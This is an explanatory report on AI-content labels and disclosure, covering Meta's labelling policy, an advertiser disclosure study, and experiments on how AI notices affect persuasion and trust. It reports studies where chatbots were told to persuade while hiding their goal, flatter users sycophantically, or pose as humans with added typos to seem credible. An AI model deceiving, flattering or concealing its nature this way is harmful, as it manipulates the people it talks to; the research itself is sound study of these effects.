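The EU does not require hobbyists to label their posts, so whether viewers see a label often depends on the platform's own policy. In May 2024, Meta began adding the label "Made with AI" if the person posting disclosed AI use or Meta found a standard AI indicator in the file.

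The indicators caused trouble because they could show that someone had used an AI tool but not how much it had changed. Many tools in Adobe Photoshop triggered the label even if AI had left 99% of the image untouched, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta acknowledged the problem in a case study, Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, and renamed the label "AI info" in July 2024. But it kept labelling the same kinds of image, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). The new wording was less wrong mainly because it was vaguer, and it did not tell viewers whether AI had invented the whole scene or removed a speck of dust.

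Instagram users rarely interacted with the AI labels they saw. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram showed the label on more than 330 million pieces of content. Users viewed these labels more than a trillion times and clicked or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 views. Many people may have understood the label without clicking. The figures leave out AI content that Meta failed to label, so they don't measure how complete its labelling was.

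### Meta's penalty for unlabelled content

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, said in March 2026 that Meta had to do more so users could "distinguish between what is real and fake", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. At the time, Meta required users to label realistic AI video and audio but not still images.

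On 2 December 2026 Meta extended the requirement to photorealistic images and said it would limit the reach of unlabelled realistic AI content. The change took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Meta said in a post, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), that it will notify creators when it limits their content. Creators can make the content eligible for recommendation again by disclosing the AI use or requesting a review. Accounts that repeatedly post unlabelled AI content will lose recommendations altogether. Cartoonish content and minimally edited images need no label.

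This policy covers the hobbyist's fake resignation video, which Article 50(4) does not. But the penalty depends on detection, and Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the policy well, because it has failed to remove realistic AI videos of abuse. Meta also concedes that its systems will sometimes be wrong, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. A photographer whose genuine picture is flagged by mistake can ask for a review, but it may be quicker to declare the picture AI-made. If many photographers do that, the policy will itself produce false labels. Fakes that Meta misses may also seem more credible because they lack the label that other fakes carry.

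### How often advertisers disclose

Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media, studied how often advertisers disclose AI use (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). In September 2026 it searched Meta's public advertising archive for the names of 509 companies and collected 37,768 images and videos. Its own detector flagged 3,379 of them (8.9%) as AI-generated or manipulated. The advertising copy mentioned AI in only two of those cases.

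The detector may have flagged some genuine files, and even a small error rate matters when most files are genuine. If it found all the AI content but wrongly flagged 1% of genuine files, about 350 of the 3,379 flagged files would be false positives. At 5%, there would be about 1,800, more than half. Advertising photographs are often heavily retouched, which could make such errors more likely. Resemble checked 971 of the files for provenance metadata, which makes detection more dependable, and found none, so its detector probably relied on the kind of forensic analysis that the Code of Practice describes as immature. The generators may never have added metadata, or it may have been lost before the files reached the archive.

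Resemble has a commercial interest in finding a lot of undisclosed AI, and the last page of its report advertises its detection models. Resemble describes every rate as a minimum because it did not scan the sound in the main collection. In a separate set of betting and crypto advertisements, sound alone accounted for 62 of the 142 fakes it found. But the rates are minimums only if there are few false positives.

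The count of two disclosures is also incomplete, because Resemble searched only the advertising copy. Meta puts an "AI info" label at the top of an advertisement or in the advertisement's menu. Social Media Today reports that Meta applies the label automatically when advertisers use certain Meta generative tools or when it detects metadata from other companies' tools. Some of the flagged advertisements may have carried a label that Resemble did not count. But a label inside a menu would probably not satisfy the EU, because the Commission says that a notice people can easily miss is not clear enough.

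The study also does not show how many advertisers broke the law. Resemble judged 70% of the fakes to be photorealistic, but not every photorealistic image is a deepfake, and it could not determine where most of the advertisements had run. The study does support the narrower finding that advertisers almost never mention AI in their copy. Even if half of the flagged files were genuine, two mentions among roughly 1,700 would be very few.

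## What people do when they are told that AI is involved

Telling people that AI is involved might make them harder to persuade, lower their trust in the content or its author, or discourage them from engaging at all. Experimental results differ across these outcomes. Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled content.

### Persuasion by a chatbot

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most direct test of an identity disclosure. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50(1) began to apply, 1,500 UK adults each chatted with an AI chatbot about one of 60 policies. The survey introduced the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade participants with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

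The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, and only the notices differed. The control group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, telling them they would be talking to a chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. A third group saw the same notice plus an intent disclosure. It warned them that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

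Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and by 13.1 points among people who saw only the identity notice. Among people who saw the intent disclosure, it rose by 6.3 points, about half as much.

The lack of a significant difference between the first two groups does not by itself prove that the identity notice was ineffective, because an experiment can easily miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat a change in persuasion of less than 3.7 points in either direction as practically none. The test ruled out any larger change. Their best estimate of the effect was 0.06 points, with a margin of about two points either way, so the notice may still have had a small effect.

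The identity notice gave people little new information, however. In every group, including the control group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the control group falsely remembered seeing an AI label. The experiment therefore tests the effect of telling people something they already know, not successful concealment, where people believe they are talking to a human.

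The intent disclosure told people something new, and those who saw it argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. It is unclear which part of the disclosure had this effect, since learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its goal could be off-putting in itself. The effect may also wear off as people get used to such notices, and it depends on operators describing their instructions honestly.

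In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who saw a notice exposing an AI agent's manipulation changed their beliefs less and had much less trust in the agent's good intentions. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups, including the one that learned of the manipulation only at the end.

Warnings about what a chatbot does don't always reduce its influence, though. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot was set up to treat whatever the user had done as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this harms relationships and well-being. Both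 lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably made people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

The contrast with the intent disclosure may come from how specific the warnings were. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew which opinion the chatbot was promoting, so they could look for flaws in its arguments. Someone who reads that a chatbot "may" flatter them has to work out whether it is doing so now, and has a motive to decide that it isn't. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that their warnings left people feeling just as understood and cared for, and those feelings may be how flattery influences them.

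### When people believe the AI is human

A test of concealment needs some participants to be mistaken about who they are talking to. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this. In the study, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, and GPT-4o argued against it. Half were told they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, and what participants were told made no significant difference.

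The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result. But the word "expert" also gave the supposed human a credential, so the experiment varied more than whether the partner was described as a human or an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design and got a different result. Their 554 participants held conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 and had negative attitudes to the vaccine. Some knew they were debating an AI. The researchers told others that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the conspiracy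 theory fell by 7 points in the AI group and by about 13 in the "human" group. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine. Participants instead saw the AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds.

This is the best evidence that concealing AI can make it more persuasive, but the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, apparently about a third of that group. Those who remained may have been the easiest to convince of anything. If the 87 had been included and had not changed their minds at all, the group's average would have been about 9 points, not far above the AI group's 7. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ from Boissin's because health matters more to people personally, or because attitudes to AI have become more negative. Either explanation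 would mean that the effect of concealment depends on the topic or the year.

For written messages, the evidence suggests that disclosure has little or no effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies. The message was labelled as the work of an "expert AI model", labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change the size of that shift, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The AI label gave many readers new information, since only 31% of those who saw no label thought that AI had written the message.

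Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and their description of the AI as an expert may have offset some distrust. When they excluded participants who did not believe the labels, messages labeled as AI-written were 1.8 points less persuasive than those labeled as human-written, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also suggest that labels may have unusually little effect on factual messages and could matter more when AI makes personal appeals. Their result may therefore not apply to the Reddit experiment, where some accounts relied on invented life stories.

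### Credibility and the disclosure penalty

An AI label can lower people's opinion of a text without making the text less persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It did not change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

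The survey used a random sample of the population, unlike most of these experiments, which used volunteer panels, so the small drop in perceived accuracy is fairly reliable for its time. It may already be out of date, because the survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The label had a smaller negative effect on people who had first read a short explanation of the technology, which suggests that people were reacting partly to its unfamiliarity.

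A label can also prompt people to check sources. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, participants checked sources more often after both short and detailed disclosures of AI use, but only the detailed ones lowered trust. The sample is tiny, but checking is arguably what a label should encourage, and studies that measure only opinions would miss it.

The penalty is larger when people judge the person who used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, and in every one, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in these experiments, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI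 use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as a statement that AI had only done the proofreading, did not remove the penalty. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the trust penalty to a sense that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the job. People who disclose it seem to depart from normal practice and to be less committed and less authentic. This would explain why good work does not protect them, since the objection is to their method.

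The penalty is not universal. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) lists similar penalties in news but mixed results in advertising, and notes that all this evidence comes from American, Dutch and British samples. Research abstracts are a partial exception. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that disclosure ended readers' suspicions about who had written an abstract and made it more trustworthy, although abstracts written entirely by AI still scored worst.

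### Why the penalty rewards concealment

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further if somebody else exposes the AI use. This is a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose that disclosure lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20% and that exposure would lower it by 30%, a figure invented for illustration. A designer who keeps quiet would then lose less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. Most people recognise AI content little better than chance, so the real risk of exposure is probably far lower.

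Some users describe pressure not to disclose that they used AI. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and another was proud of the work but worried about stigma. Dibia cites an analysis of 14,419 self-published novels in which none of the books with a lot of detected AI text disclosed any AI use. Those books sold at commercial scale and displaced others from the top ranks.

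A legal duty to disclose does not remove this incentive, because mandatory disclosures carry the penalty too. A poorly enforced duty mainly hurts the people who obey it. Schilke and Reimann argue in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply if an organisation enforces its policy strictly, for instance with AI detectors. But detectors make mistakes, and a false accusation could bring the heaviest loss of trust on someone who used no AI.

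### Willingness to engage

In the persuasion experiments, most people stayed in the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete two rounds of chat, and of the 1,025 who reached a disclosure card, only 15 left before the chat began. But the participants were paid, whereas someone who gets an unsolicited message from a campaign can ignore it.

Two older experiments suggest that disclosure matters more at this stage. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019, a voice bot made sales calls for a financial services company. Customers bought far less when the bot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine. In the same year, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate. Bots posing as humans were better than real humans at getting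 people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. In both experiments the notice corrected a mistaken belief, which the identity notice in the 2026 chatbot experiment hardly ever did.

Those bots predate today's language models, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to the present. More recent evidence is thinner but points the same way. According to *How to Disclose?* (2026), a 2024 study in the logistics industry found that people were less likely to respond to AI voice callers that identified themselves, and that human touches such as filler words made people engage more. But another study from that year found that people continued to trust agents with cloned voices after learning that AI was involved.

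A notice can therefore reduce an AI system's total influence without making any single conversation less persuasive. If a quarter of the people a campaign contacts refuse to talk to a machine and the rest are persuaded as much as before, the campaign's overall effect falls by about a quarter. Experiments that measure only the people who stay would show no effect from the notice.

### What labels do to unlabelled items

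When some items carry a warning, people tend to believe the ones without a warning more. This is the implied truth effect, which researchers first studied with fact-checking labels. Readers assume that someone has checked an unlabelled headline, when often nobody has. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) note in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that the effect persists even after people hear how the labelling works.

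With AI labels, the mistake requires one more inference. The reader has to infer first that an unlabelled image is not AI-made, and then that the claim beside it is true. The second inference is invalid because a genuine photograph can accompany a false claim.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people make this mistake. They showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU 24 social media posts, each pairing a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and the last saw a third of the posts mislabelled.

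Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images, which they did 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong.

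These effects are small, and the posts came from fact-checking sites, so they didn't reflect a normal feed's mix. The direction of the effects is still worrying for any system that, like Meta's, misses some AI content. With art, a missing label may benefit the artist. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who saw no labels tended to credit the works they liked to humans, even when AI had made them.

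Mitrevska and colleagues suggest labelling human-made content as well, so that the absence of a label means less. Accurate labels would then matter more, because viewers who cannot tell whether a face is real have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. The team recorded brain activity and eye movements in 30 people looking at faces, and the brain responses they measured varied with the label but not with whether the face was real.

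### Whether an ineffective notice makes concealment harmless

In the chatbot experiment, a notice about AI did not change how far the chatbot persuaded people. This does not show that hiding AI is harmless, because nearly everyone knew they were talking to AI, with or without the notice. Concealment should be judged by comparing people who know that AI is involved with people who mistakenly think it is not. Boissin and colleagues made roughly that comparison and found no difference, while Ballot and colleagues found a large one. If Ballot and colleagues are right, an operator who wants to change people's minds about health has a reason to pose as a human.

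Even if the two groups were equally persuaded, that would settle the question for only one kind of harm. None of these persuasion experiments measured whether people who were mistaken about AI involvement confided more than they otherwise would, and the argument from consent does not depend on measurements.

The result is still evidence that an identity notice does not protect people from manipulation. People who know they are talking to a chatbot can still move 13 points towards the position it was told to argue. In the same experiment, learning the chatbot's goal halved that shift to about 6 points.
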